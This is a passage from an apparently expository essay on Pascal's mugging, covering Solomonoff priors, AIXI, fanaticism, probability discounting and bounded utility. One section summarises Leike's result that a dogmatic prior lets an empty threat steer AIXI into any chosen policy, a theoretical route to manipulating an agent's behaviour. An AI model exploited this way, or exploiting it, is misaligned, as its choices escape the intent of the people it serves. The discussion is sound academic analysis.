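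This helps with zeros and ones, but not with the mugger, because the theorem is about differences between probabilities and the mugging depends on their ratios. Two agents that give the mugger's story probabilities of 10^-301 and 10^-211 agree to within 10^-210, so they satisfy any reasonable standard of convergence before they have seen anything. Hutter also proves convergence in ratio, but only for the probabilities of symbols that occur, not for those of events that never happen.

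An agent can't use its senses to distinguish between stories that differ only in what happens outside its universe. A LessWrong commenter thought that an agent could quickly update away even a factor of 2^1000 once it turned on its senses, but that wouldn't work for such stories.

Neth raises a further problem for agents that could exist. No computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any proposed predictor, we can write a program that always prints the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability (or either bit, if the probabilities are equal), so the predictor never learns the pattern. Real agents could therefore only approximate Solomonoff induction, and Neth shows that different computable approximations don't always converge, even with unlimited data.

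People who blame the decision rule can cite all this. The theorems support the agent's forecasts, and changing a probability of 10^-301 by a factor of 10^90 makes no practical difference to a forecast. The prior may be perfectly good for forecasting, but an agent that multiplies this probability by 3^^^^3 and acts on the result needs it to be far more precise, like someone who reads a bathroom scale to 300 decimal places.

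People who blame the prior can reply that an agent maximising expected utility needs some probability for the mugger's story. If good prediction leaves that probability open, we can choose it on other grounds, such as how unlikely anyone is to control 3^^^^3 lives. But changing the universal machine that defines the prior would not be enough, because reducing the probability from 2^-1000 to 1/3^^^^3 this way would need a translator between the machines about log2(3^^^^3) bits long, which nobody could write.

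The dependence on the machine defeats the simplest version of the defence, that the mugger's probability must be correct because Solomonoff induction predicts so well, though it doesn't settle which side is right. A defender could insist on the most natural machine, but as Sterkenburg says, this would take an independent argument, because the theorems justify all the universal machines equally.

### Would the agent learn not to pay?

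AIXI is an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It has a Solomonoff prior over environments that respond to its actions, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. One LessWrong commenter claimed that AIXI would eventually stop giving in to any mugging with finite stakes, because each broken promise would lower the probability of the mugger's story. A larger promise would only take longer to discredit. Another commenter noted that Hutter's rewards have a maximum, so AIXI never faces stakes like 3^^^^3.

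To see what learning can do without a maximum, suppose the mugger returns every morning for another five dollars, each time promising to save 3^^^^3 lives by evening and prove it. If he fails on the first evening, that refutes the hypothesis that he delivers on day one. It doesn't refute the hypothesis that he first delivers on some later day n, and specifying n takes few extra bits. If his story has a prior probability of 2^-1000, the probability that he first delivers on day n is still roughly 2^-1000/(n (log2 n)^2).

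After a million broken promises, or about 2,700 years, the probability has fallen from around 10^-301 to around 10^-310. Each morning the agent was practically certain that the mugger would break his promise, and it was right every time, so its forecasts are not at fault. Yet it keeps paying until the number of broken promises is itself too large to write down, and it never stops if the mugger raises his offer fast enough each day.

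A threat can be even harder to learn about than a promise. If the mugger threatens to do something terrible unless he is paid, an agent that always pays never finds out whether he would have done it. The prediction theorems cover only the observations the agent gets, not those it would have got by acting differently.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows that an empty threat can control AIXI even when rewards are bounded. We can pick a policy, however foolish, and construct a universal prior (which he calls dogmatic) on which any departure from the policy very probably leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the policy and never discovers that the threat is empty. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the construction works as long as the policy's value in the true environment isn't too small. The dogmatic prior still has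 the dominance property because it is universal.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that it maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains. But the weights in this average come from the universal prior, so an agent with a dogmatic prior is also optimal when its own prior supplies the weights. Leike concludes that measures of intelligence based on such averages are entirely subjective.

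Yudkowsky's original mugging gives the agent no chance to learn. The stranger asks once, and the victims are in a universe the agent can't observe. If the hypotheses about their fate predict the same observations, Bayes's rule never changes the relative probabilities of those hypotheses. Long-run convergence can't help the agent with a decision it has to make now.

### AIXI with other utility functions

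AIXI maximises only its own reward, so victims it never observes wouldn't affect its choices. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend it to other utility functions, which can depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. They change what the agent values but keep its belief distribution, which is the kind of separation the defence of the prior relies on. They say that objective guarantees of optimality or convergence are difficult to prove in such a general setting.

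Their version of AIXI works with any continuous utility function. Roughly, a utility function is continuous if a long enough opening stretch of a history determines its utility as precisely as we like. If there are finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, a continuous utility function on infinite histories has to be bounded. So their extension doesn't cover the unbounded utilities that cause the trouble.

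Programs that print a few observations and then stop create another difference between predicting and choosing. Because of them, the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to less than 1. A forecaster can ignore the programs that have stopped and rescale the rest, but an agent has to decide what the missing probability means. Wyeth and Hutter consider treating it as a chance of death, which requires a utility for histories that end. They think it equally natural to treat it as ignorance, so that the missing probability could belong to any continuation.

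In one example, the agent can take a reward of 1 at every step, or a reward of 2 but with a 1/2 chance each time that the environment ends before the reward arrives. A reward at step t counts for 2^-t of its face value. If death is worth nothing, the safe policy has a value of 1 and the risky one 2/3. If the agent instead rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1, as a forecaster might, the risky policy would have a value of 2 and the agent would prefer it. A cautious agent that treats the missing probability as ignorance might assume the worst continuation. If utilities are bounded, this only makes the agent pessimistic. If they have no lower bound, any missing probability gives an action a value of minus infinity, even when no mugger has made a claim.

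### A different rule with the same prior

Leike also studies an agent that keeps its prior but doesn't maximise expected utility over all its hypotheses at once. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, does what would be best if that hypothesis were true, and after a while picks again. Leike proves that, in the environments he considers, the value this agent achieves converges to that of the best policy, whereas AIXI's doesn't always.

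If the mugger's story has a probability of 10^-301, an agent using Thompson sampling picks that story to act on about once in 10^301 draws, however many lives are at stake. It therefore keeps its money without changing its beliefs. But it also neglects plausible risks. If it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a mushroom is deadly, then 99 times out of 100 it will act as though the mushroom is harmless, and may well eat it.

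The protection also depends on the tiny probability being spread across hypotheses. Suppose instead that the agent is certain the mugger runs an honest lottery with a 2^-1000 chance of saving 3^^^^3 lives. Every hypothesis it can pick then includes this lottery, so it maximises expected utility assuming its chosen hypothesis is true, and buys a ticket.

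## The same problem when the chances are given

To test whether the prior is to blame for the mugging, we can replace the mugger's strange claim with a lottery that the agent is certain is honest. The agent then knows its chances, so a better prior wouldn't help. If it still gives up something valuable for a tiny chance of a reward, changing its prior can't be the whole solution.

### The St Petersburg lottery

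In the St Petersburg game, a casino pays 2^n dollars if a coin takes n tosses to land heads. The game goes back to a letter that the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713. The expected payout is infinite, so someone who maximises expected money should give everything they own for a ticket. Yet half of all tickets pay only $2, and only one in 512 pays more than $1,000.

Real casinos have limited funds. If this one could pay no more than 2^40 dollars, or about $1.1 trillion, a ticket would be worth $41. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli answered differently in 1738, arguing that an extra dollar means less to someone who already has a lot of them. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, a ticket is worth $4 to someone with no other money. But if the casino raises the prizes to e^(2^n) dollars, the utility of each prize is 2^n, and the expected utility is infinite again. The mathematician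 Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that the casino can make the expected utility infinite in this way for any utility function without an upper limit.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) consider an agent faced with two independent games of this kind, both paying out in utility. The agent plays the first and wins a finite prize. The second game still has infinite expected utility, so the agent would trade its winnings, however large, for a ticket to the second game. It knew before playing that it would want to make this trade, yet at that point it had no reason to prefer either game.

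We could avoid the problem by denying that a lottery can have infinitely many prizes, but a finite series of finite offers is harder to dismiss.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years but works with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers you 100 years with probability 0.999^2. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 693 trades, your ticket is slightly more likely to fail than to work. After 50,000, it would give you 10^50,000 years if it worked, but the probability of that is about 2 × 10^-22, and you almost certainly die that night.

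Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so an agent that values every happy year equally accepts them all. The devil's offers also attract people who have never heard of expected utility, because in every trade, losing a thousandth of your chance seems minor compared with living ten times as long.

Yudkowsky described a more extreme version in 2009, the Lifespan Dilemma, based on an argument by Wei Dai. You begin with an 80 per cent chance of living for 10^(10^10) years, and will otherwise die within the hour. Accepting an offer multiplies your chance of survival by 0.999999 and raises ten to the power of your old lifespan to give your new one. After about 2.3 billion offers, your chance of surviving the hour is 10^-1000. The dealer, who charged you a penny for the first trade, now offers to restore your original chances for another penny. If you accept, you will have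 paid two pence in total to return to where you started. Yudkowsky admitted that the dilemma confused him.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that anyone who ranks gambles like these must accept at least one of three unattractive positions:

- Recklessness, or fanaticism: for any finite payoff x, however good, and any positive probability p, however small, there is a finite payoff y such that a chance p of y is better than x for certain.
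- Timidity: however strictly we define a "slight" decrease in probability, there is some payoff x and some slight decrease from p to q such that a chance q of y is never better than a chance p of x, however large y is.
- Intransitivity: there are gambles A, B and C such that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

To see why, suppose an agent is not timid. Then for some definition of "slight" (say, a decrease of 0.1 per cent), a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight decrease in its probability. We can start with x for certain and repeatedly trade a slight decrease in probability for a payoff large enough that the agent prefers each gamble to the one before it. About 693,000 decreases of 0.1 per cent bring the probability down to 2^-1000, and we could continue to any positive probability. If the agent's preferences are transitive,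 it prefers the last gamble to x for certain, so it is reckless.

This proof doesn't use a prior or a utility function. An agent that maximises expected utility is timid if its utility is bounded and reckless if its utility is unbounded, since it then only needs a payoff more than 1/p times as valuable as x. Ordinary caution doesn't change this. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a cautious agent gives less weight to its chances of a good result. It might, for instance, square them, so that a 2^-1000 chance of a prize counts as only 2^-2000. But if utility is unbounded, some prize is large enough to make up for that too.

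The same choice arises for threats. An agent that isn't reckless about suffering must sometimes turn down an enormous reduction in possible suffering because the suffering that remains would be slightly more likely. Beckstead and Thomas find this even harder to accept than timidity about happy years.

They show that timidity, which may sound like the most sensible option, has odd consequences even with quite ordinary probabilities. Suppose a raffle has a one in ten chance of saving 1,000 lives. The organisers change the prize so that a win saves 10,000 lives 99 times out of 100, and 999 lives the other time, which is surely an improvement. They then change the two numbers to 100,000 and 998, which is surely another. After 1,000 such changes, a win saves 10^1003 lives 99 times out of 100 and nobody the other time. An agent might be so timid that it prefers a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 lives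 to a 0.099 chance of saving any number, however large. It must then object to at least one of these changes, although each multiplies the likely benefit by ten and risks only one life.

An agent with intransitive preferences can accept every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But a dealer can then trade it back to the first ticket and charge it along the way, as in the Lifespan Dilemma. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to accept intransitivity, but they think it would be fair to become more confident in it after seeing what the alternatives involve.

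### Who would believe the devil?

Someone who blames the prior can reply that nobody gets these offers. An agent shown a ticket for 10^50,000 years of life should doubt that the devil can deliver them, whatever probability he prints on it. Suppose the agent thinks the chance that the devil can provide N years is proportional to 1/N, as it might with a leverage penalty. Multiplying the payoff by ten then divides the chance of delivery by ten, and each trade lowers the expected number of years by 0.1 per cent. So the agent refuses to trade, even though it maximises expected utility and values every year equally.

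This is a good reply as far as the agent's money is concerned, because the right prior could keep the agent from acting absurdly in every situation it is likely to meet. But its preferences are as reckless as before, and if it ever became certain that the devil was honest, it would make all 50,000 trades. We would think badly of a man willing to sell his children for a trillion dollars, even if we knew nobody would ever offer him the money. If we can criticise preferences in this way, the prior hides the problem without removing it. The reply may be enough if only an agent's actual choices matter.

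It also depends on the stakes being incredible, but they are credible in Balfour's *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, a dialogue set in a pub. The mugger tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The brewery that makes Pascal's ale is also developing the only vaccine, and it needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill. On this argument, Pascal must buy the mugger a pint.

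Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion, and the story about the brewery one in a million if the plague is real. Together that is one in a quadrillion (10^-15). The mugger then points out that Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years. With a billion people alive at any time, around ten quadrillion could still be born, so the pint saves an expected ten lives. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99 per cent chance of dying out early anyway. That still leaves a tenth of a life, and he buys the pint. (The mugger says a tenth of a life is 200 days, but by his own figure of 20,000 days in a life it is 2,000.)

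One in a quadrillion is less arbitrary than it looks. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that some trivial purchase this year will decide whether humanity survives. If people make about ten trillion purchases a year, the chance that it will be this pint is one in a quadrillion. The estimate of the stakes is also fairly conventional. The mugger then warns Pascal that he will now face the same problem about humanity's future every waking moment. For instance, driving to one shop instead of another might cause a collision with a diplomat who was about to prevent a nuclear war.

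Pascal answers that the other shop could just as easily lead to disaster, so the risks might as well be equal. The mugger replies that even the smallest difference between them would decide the matter. That is true with 3^^^^3 lives at stake, but not with ten quadrillion. If £2 is worth a thousandth of a life, Pascal can keep it as long as the chance that buying the pint dooms humanity is at least 99 per cent of the chance that it saves humanity. That seems reasonable to believe for most pints and shopping trips.

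Cancellation doesn't help when the evidence clearly favours one side. A small donation to a project that tracks asteroids is more likely to prevent an impact than to cause one, even if the difference is one in a quadrillion. Neither the stakes nor the chances are far-fetched here, so a better prior wouldn't change them much. The agent has to decide whether to care about such a small chance of such a large benefit, and many people think it should.

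### The case for fanaticism

If every way of avoiding fanaticism is worse than fanaticism, perhaps neither the prior nor the decision theory is at fault. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) begins with a choice between two charities. Donating $2,000 to the first will certainly save one person from dying of malaria. The second studies whether computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter, could run blissful minds in the distant future, and donating to it has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson thinks that funding the research is better, however small the chance, and that it would still be better if the number of lives were finite but large enough.

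He admits that this strikes most people as absurd, but he doesn't trust our intuitions about small probabilities. He cites a study in which jurors were as willing to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false positive was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. These mistakes show that people often treat small chances as zero when they shouldn't, but not that doing so is a mistake when the chance is 10^-22.

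Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that our opposition to fanaticism is more than a first impression, because it grows stronger the more we think about it.

Wilkinson's simplest argument is that a large enough increase in value can always make up for some slight decrease in probability, which leads to fanaticism by the same steps as the devil's trades. He concedes that a critic might deny this premise, and *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (Bottomley and Williamson, 2024) makes the same point. He therefore relies more on an argument about events that the agent can't affect. It comes from Derek Parfit's objection that, on some theories, we would have to study ancient Egypt before deciding whether to have children, because the answer would depend on how happy the Egyptians were.

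Beckstead and Thomas give a version of this argument that applies to every timid agent. Suppose there is a probability p that n people live in a distant galaxy, and nothing we do affects them. We can choose between two projects. The first has probability q of creating n lives here, and can succeed only if the distant galaxy is empty. The second creates N lives here if the distant people exist, so it succeeds with probability p. If p is more than a trillion times q, and N is a trillion times n, the second project seems obviously better.

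If we include the distant people in the totals, the universe contains n people with probability p + q under the first project, and n + N people with probability p under the second. The difference between p + q and p is very slight, but for a timid agent there are values of n, p and q at which no increase in the number of people can make up for it. In such a case, the agent won't prefer the second project, and the only reason is that some people it can never meet might exist.

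This is a serious objection to timidity. An agent could try to escape it by counting only the difference its own choice makes. But opponents of fanaticism don't need to show that timidity has no problems, because fanaticism has serious problems too.

One of them is the strange behaviour we saw in the St Petersburg game. Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatic faces it, even one that doesn't maximise expected utility. Given any payoff x0, a fanatic will think that a 1/2 chance of some x1 is better than x0 for certain, a 1/4 chance of some x2 is better than x1 for certain, and so on. Now suppose a single gamble offers a 1/2 chance of x1, a 1/4 chance of x2, a 1/8 chance of x3 and so on. This gamble is at least as good as a 1/4 chance of x2 alone, so it is better than x1. By the same reasoning, it is better than x2, x3 and every other possible prize. The fanatic must either accept that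 a gamble can be better than all of its possible outcomes, or deny that one gamble is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

Fanatics also become obsessed with infinity. If some finite payoff is good enough to justify taking a one-in-a-trillion chance, an infinite payoff certainly is. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a distant civilisation that can either build a utopia or look for a way to create infinite value. Its scientists are almost sure that the search is hopeless, and they are right. If the civilisation is fanatical, it devotes nearly all its resources to the search and continues even as it becomes more and more certain that the search will fail.

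The argument is far from settled, and it may be hard to remain neutral. Suppose you think the value of additional lives is probably bounded, but give a 1 per cent chance to the view that each life matters as much as the last. Some philosophers think we should handle uncertainty about values as we do uncertainty about facts, by maximising expected utility. On certain assumptions, your overall utility function is then a weighted sum of the two views' utility functions. A bounded function plus any positive multiple of an unbounded one is unbounded, so you end up a fanatic. Beckstead and Thomas think we could equally treat this result as an objection to the method. One alternative is to follow whichever view you find most probable.

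Even a convinced fanatic doesn't have to pay Pascal's mugger. Fanaticism implies that for any given probability, some payoff is large enough to justify paying, but the probability that the mugger delivers may fall as his offer rises, so he may never make a large enough offer. An answer to the Effective Altruism Forum question *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* also distinguishes benefits to oneself from benefits to others. The answerer finds it at least slightly plausible that a person's utility for their own life is bounded, but not that we may put a bound on the value of other people's lives. On that view, someone could turn down Bostrom's mugger, who offers Pascal extra happy days, and still be a fanatic about saving other people's lives.

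### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli had a simpler answer to his own puzzle. He wrote in a 1714 letter that very improbable cases must be "neglected and assumed to be zero". Later that century, the naturalist Buffon put the threshold at one in 10,000, about the chance that a man of 56 would die within the next day. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) and named it Nicolausian discounting.

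Monton argues that you only live once. People often defend maximising expected value by saying that it works well in the long run, because the average result of enough independent gambles is very likely to be close to the expected one. But nobody can take a one in 10^22 gamble enough times in one life to have any real hope of winning. Wilkinson grants that this is a good point about choices that affect only your own life, but he thinks it is weaker for moral choices, because how the world goes depends on the choices of many agents, and some of their unlikely gambles will succeed. Even so, if 10 billion people each took a billion one in 10^22 gambles, there would be only a one in 1,000 chance of a single win among them.

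In 2014, the philosopher Nicholas Smith gave another argument for ignoring small probabilities. Every theory lets us ignore outcomes with a probability of zero. But we can't measure probabilities with perfect precision, so any rule we follow must allow for some small error e, and we may therefore ignore outcomes with a probability below e. Wilkinson replies that this new rule must allow for error too, so we may also ignore outcomes below 2e, then 3e, and so on until we may ignore everything.

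In *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, Kaj Sotala tried to derive a threshold from the length of a life. He suggests ignoring a probability if you would expect the event to happen less than once over all the times in your life when you could take that kind of gamble. Suppose someone offers to create 10^100 happy lives, and you think there is a 10^-21 chance that he will. If you could accept one such offer every second for 60 years, you would make about 1.9 billion deals, and the chance that even one of them produced the lives would be about two in a trillion.

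Sotala admits that "less than once" is too strict. Most people never have a serious car crash, so on this rule they shouldn't wear seat belts. We could lower the limit to a hundredth or a thousandth of an occurrence, but he couldn't find a principled way to choose the number. One of his commenters says that choosing it just rules out the mugging by definition.

Another commenter says he would get rich if everyone followed the rule. He would sell 10,000 tickets in an "inverse lottery", which pays each holder $1, except for one loser who has to pay $20,000. Each player would ignore the one-in-10,000 chance of losing and think the ticket was free money. He would pay out $9,999 and collect $20,000.

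### One outcome or many?

The probability of an outcome depends on how finely we describe it. Suppose an agent ignores every outcome with a probability below one in 1,000. It can buy a £1 raffle ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning £1,000. Its expected winnings are £10, so it buys the ticket.

The organisers then replace the prize with 100 different prizes, from £1,000.01 to £1,001.00, all equally likely. The chance of winning something is still 1 per cent, but the chance of winning any particular amount is now one in 10,000. The agent ignores all 100 prizes and refuses to buy a ticket, even though every prize is larger than before.

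A commenter on Sotala's post gives a medical example. An unhealthy diet might give you a one in a million chance of getting each of a million diseases. An agent that considers the diseases separately ignores them all because each is so unlikely, but if they are independent, its chance of getting at least one is about 63 per cent. When outcomes vary continuously, the agent ignores every possible outcome. If a drug extends your life by a random length of time between zero and one year, each exact length has a probability of zero.

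Pietro Cibinel (2023) uses lotteries like these to pose a dilemma for Nicolausian discounting. Every outcome is improbable, but the agent clearly shouldn't ignore them all, so it needs a way to tell which ones it may ignore.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair they call tail discounting. The agent ranks a gamble's possible results from worst to best and sets aside a small amount of probability at each end. It chooses the gamble with the highest expected value in the part that remains, and considers the extremes only to break a tie. In the raffle, the chance of winning at least £1,000 is 1 per cent however many prizes there are, so the agent buys a ticket in both cases.

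This solves the problem of splitting, but the threshold itself still causes trouble. Suppose it is one in 100,000. A chance of 0.00000999 of creating 10^80 happy lives is then no better than a chance of 0.00001001 of creating one. The agent is still reckless just above the threshold, where it will give up any certain benefit for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough reward. It is hard to see why that is reasonable if doing the same for a 0.000009 chance is not. So the rule protects the agent only from muggers who are sufficiently implausible. Making the threshold vague might soften the contrast, but some long shots would still be above it.

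### Risks that add up

Yoaav Isaacs (2016) argues in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* that Smith's version of discounting must either violate dominance reasoning or allow an agent to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards. Suppose an agent ignores chances below one in 1,000, and a man offers it a penny to let him mark one card in a pack of 2,000. He will later draw one card at random, and if it is marked, the agent dies. The agent accepts, and before drawing, he offers another penny to mark a second card. If the agent ignores the extra risk every time, it lets him mark all 2,000 cards, and ends up with £20 and no chance of surviving the draw.

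An agent that uses tail discounting stops after a card or two, because it looks at the total chance of death. But small risks can still add up over time. Suppose it can earn a penny every day by drawing from a pack with one marked card. Each day's risk is one in 2,000, which is below the threshold, so it plays. After 1,386 draws, it is more likely to be dead than alive.

The agent could apply the threshold to its plan for its whole life instead of to each choice. It would then refuse to start drawing cards and would wear a seat belt. But the small chances that muggers are telling the truth add up in the same way. If the agent meets a mugger like Balfour's every second for 60 years, with a one in a quadrillion chance each time, the chance that at least one is telling the truth is about two in a million. An agent with a threshold of one in a million would pay them all, although it would ignore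 each one alone. Sotala noticed a similar problem with his own rule and asked whether the relevant lifetime was that of the individual or the whole species. This matters because a larger group can ignore fewer long shots.

An agent that plans ahead may also fail to stick to its plan. Petra Kosonen's *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* (2024) shows that people who ignore small probabilities violate independence, an axiom of expected utility theory, and that others can therefore exploit them for money. Roughly, independence means that if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it when you get to play only if a coin lands heads.

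For example, suppose an agent with a threshold of one in 1,000 holds a ticket for a draw in two stages. It has a one in 20 chance of reaching the second stage, where it has a one in 100 chance of winning £1 million. The overall chance of winning is one in 2,000, so the agent treats the ticket as worthless. It pays a penny to replace the second stage with a certain £1. If it then reaches the second stage, it can choose between £1 and a one in 100 chance of £1 million. That chance is above the threshold, so it pays another penny to switch back. It now has the ticket it started with and has lost two pence. If it fails at the first stage, it has lost one penny and gained nothing.

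An agent that foresees this could refuse the first trade, or make it and resolve not to switch back. Kosonen discusses several such responses and concludes that the money pump still makes discounting less plausible. A resolute agent doesn't lose its two pence, but it has to choose £1 over a one in 100 chance of £1 million because of a plan it made when that chance was smaller.

Recent work suggests that no better decision rule will eliminate every fanatical choice. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney argues that satisfying our intuitions against fanaticism in every case conflicts with three very plausible principles. The first is that preferences shouldn't go in a circle. The second is a minimal dominance principle, simplified here to preferring a better certain outcome to a worse one. The third is that any outcome could be made better or worse.

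The conflict appears when we apply the intuition to small changes in probability, wherever they occur. Suppose an agent would never sacrifice a life to raise the probability of anything by one in a million, however good that thing was. It prefers doing nothing to sacrificing one life for a one in a million chance of saving a billion. It prefers sacrificing one life for that chance to sacrificing two lives for a two in a million chance, and so on for a million steps. The last option is to sacrifice a million lives and save a billion for certain. That is much better than doing nothing, so the agent's preferences are circular.

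Tail discounting avoids the circle only because it ignores a rise in probability from zero to just below the threshold and gives enormous weight to a slight rise that crosses it. An agent can therefore refuse the mugger's offer without contradiction, but can't consistently refuse every large sacrifice for a tiny improvement in the odds.

Tarsney (2026) defends a middle position in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, a survey of the debate. He thinks rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite. If he is right, two agents with the same prior and the same values could disagree about whether to buy a ticket in an honest lottery with a 2^-1000 chance of saving 3^^^^3 lives, without either making a mistake.

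## Bounded utility functions

An agent can keep its Solomonoff prior, maximise expected utility and still refuse a ticket that really has a 2^-1000 chance of saving 3^^^^3 lives, as long as there is a low enough limit to how much it values anything. Let M be the difference between the highest and lowest utilities it can assign. If paying the mugger moves a probability of p from one outcome to another, the agent's expected utility changes by at most p × M. If losing the money lowers its utility by c, the agent pays only if p is greater than c/M.

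Suppose M is a billion times c. The mugger then succeeds only if the probability that he is telling the truth is above one in a billion, and Balfour's mugger, at one in a quadrillion, falls far short. If M is 10^30 times c, the threshold is 10^-30. A story that needs 100 extra bits has a probability of about 8 × 10^-31, which is just below the threshold, but one that needs 99 could succeed.

If the agent's utility function is bounded, the mugger can no longer improve his chances by naming a larger number or changing what he offers. Penalties on running time and leverage both failed when he offered one brief moment worth 3^^^^3 ordinary lives, but an agent with a low enough bound doesn't value any moment that much. A bound also handles infinite populations, to which we should give some probability, as Mennen notes in *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*.

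Bounding utility also avoids some of the problems with ignoring small probabilities, since the agent still adds up every risk, however small. It won't let a stranger mark 2,000 cards for a penny each, because each marked card lowers its expected utility by a 2,000th of the value of its life. It also doesn't matter to the agent whether a raffle has one prize or 100 slightly different ones.

Any bound makes expected utility converge, but resistance to mugging depends on the size of M/c and on where the agent's current utility lies between its lower and upper bounds. An agent that is already 99.9 per cent of the way to the upper bound can gain only a thousandth of M from a promise, but could lose nearly all of M if a threat came true.

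### Do the axioms require a bound?

In Savage's theory, an act is any assignment of an outcome to every possible state of the world. Savage didn't realise when he published his axioms that they imply bounded utility. Peter Fishburn later proved it, and Savage included the result in the second edition of his book, according to the discussion under the LessWrong post *Utility need not be bounded*.

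The axiom responsible is Savage's seventh, P7. Roughly, if you think one act is at least as good as every outcome a second act could have, you must also think the first act is at least as good as the second. This leads to a contradiction if utility is unbounded.

Let A be a St Petersburg game with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on units of utility. Let B be the same game, but with a prize of 3 instead of 2 for heads on the first toss. B is better than A because it gives a larger prize half the time and never a smaller one. But A is better than any single prize, because enough of A's prizes together contribute more expected utility than that prize does. A is therefore better than every prize B could give, so by P7 it must be at least as good as B, which contradicts B being better. An agent with bounded utility avoids the contradiction because the prizes can't keep doubling.

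This is a good argument for a bound, but only if the agent must have preferences about games like A and B. *Utility need not be bounded* points out that anyone who prefers Savage's axioms because they bound utility needs some other reason to believe in the bound, or the argument is circular. The paper proposes revised axioms that leave out the worst infinite games. It compares this to integration, where mathematicians start with simple functions, extend the definition of the integral as far as limits allow, and accept that some functions have no integral. The sine function has no integral over the whole real line, for example, but mathematicians don't conclude that the real numbers must be bounded. The revised axioms allow every utility function that Savage's do, and some unbounded ones too. They also allow milder infinite games, such as a St Petersburg game whose prizes rise by a fixed amount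 instead of doubling.

A critic replied that some people do give a positive probability to being offered the original game, and can say whether they would accept. He compared leaving the game out to claiming to get around Arrow's theorem, an impossibility result about voting, by excluding the elections that cause trouble. The author answered that one can always ask "yes, but what if?", and that a theory of rational preference needn't cover every such question. Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's rival theory also permits unbounded utility. Its agents have preferences only about gambles that their world already contains, so nobody can construct a St Petersburg game just by describing it.

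A game that no casino could offer is easy to exclude, but under de Blanc's assumptions, an agent with a Solomonoff prior and unbounded utility has no finite expected utility for any action, including ordinary ones. Axioms that excluded all such gambles would therefore not help it decide whether to pay the mugger or eat breakfast. To escape Savage's conclusion by excluding these gambles, the agent would also have to change its prior.

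Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't settle whether utility must be bounded, because they guarantee nothing about gambles with infinitely many outcomes. One LessWrong user argues that this removes the paradox, which arises only if utility is unbounded and expected utility also applies to infinite gambles. According to the user, these assumptions can't both hold, because expected utility applies to infinite gambles only if utility is bounded.

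That seems right about the divergent sums, but not about the mugging. A lottery that saves 3^^^^3 lives with probability 2^-1000, and otherwise does nothing, has only two outcomes, so the axioms apply to it in full. An agent that values every life equally can satisfy all of them and still buy a ticket.

A stronger axiom of continuity would require utility to be bounded. Under this axiom, if an agent prefers every gamble in a series to a fixed prize, and the probabilities in the series approach those of a final gamble, the agent must consider the final gamble at least as good as the prize. An agent with unbounded utility could face a series of gambles that offer a 1/2 chance of 4 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 8, a 1/8 chance of 16 and so on, with nothing otherwise. Each gamble has an expected utility of 2 units, so the agent prefers it to 1 unit for certain. But the series approaches a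 certainty of nothing, which is worse than 1 unit, so the agent violates the axiom. A fanatic will reject the axiom, though, because it rules out fanaticism almost directly.

Hutter bounded AIXI's rewards without needing any of these arguments. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later rewards by 0.1 per cent per step, its total discounted reward can't exceed 1,000, so its expected total is finite in every environment. This is a good reason for a designer to choose a bound, but it isn't evidence that people have one. A bound also doesn't protect the agent from a threat it finds probable, and Leike's dogmatic prior can control AIXI by making such a threat probable.

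### What our choices reveal

Mennen argues that treating unbounded utility as the default was never justified. People discussing the mugging usually assume that a world with n times as many happy lives is n times as good. He has never seen anyone defend this assumption, and he thinks our preferences plainly violate it.

In one of Mennen's examples, humanity can either be certain of growing into a civilisation of 10^100 happy people, or take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 10^102 happy people and a 90 per cent chance of immediate extinction. The gamble has ten times the expected number of lives, but Mennen thinks almost everyone would find it crazy. A commenter objected that extinction might be bad in itself, beyond the loss of lives. Mennen replied that we can choose populations large enough to outweigh any fixed penalty for extinction.

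In another case, you can either live normally for some number of years, or live one normal year and then repeat it that many times, losing your memory of it each time. If the value of a life were just the sum of the values of its years, it would be best to repeat a year at least as good as the average. Hardly anyone wants this, because we care about how the parts of our lives fit together.

These examples show that value isn't proportional to the number of lives or years, but they don't show that it is bounded. Suppose the value of a population is the base-10 logarithm of its size, and extinction is worth nothing. The certain civilisation is then worth 100 and the gamble only 10.2, even though the logarithm has no upper limit.

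Mennen's better argument starts from the fact that an agent maximising unbounded utility is a fanatic, so it doesn't look for clever reasons to turn down a tiny chance of a good enough outcome. He therefore thinks the mugging is the best test of whether someone's utility is bounded. People refuse to pay however much the mugger offers, so he concludes that their utility is bounded.

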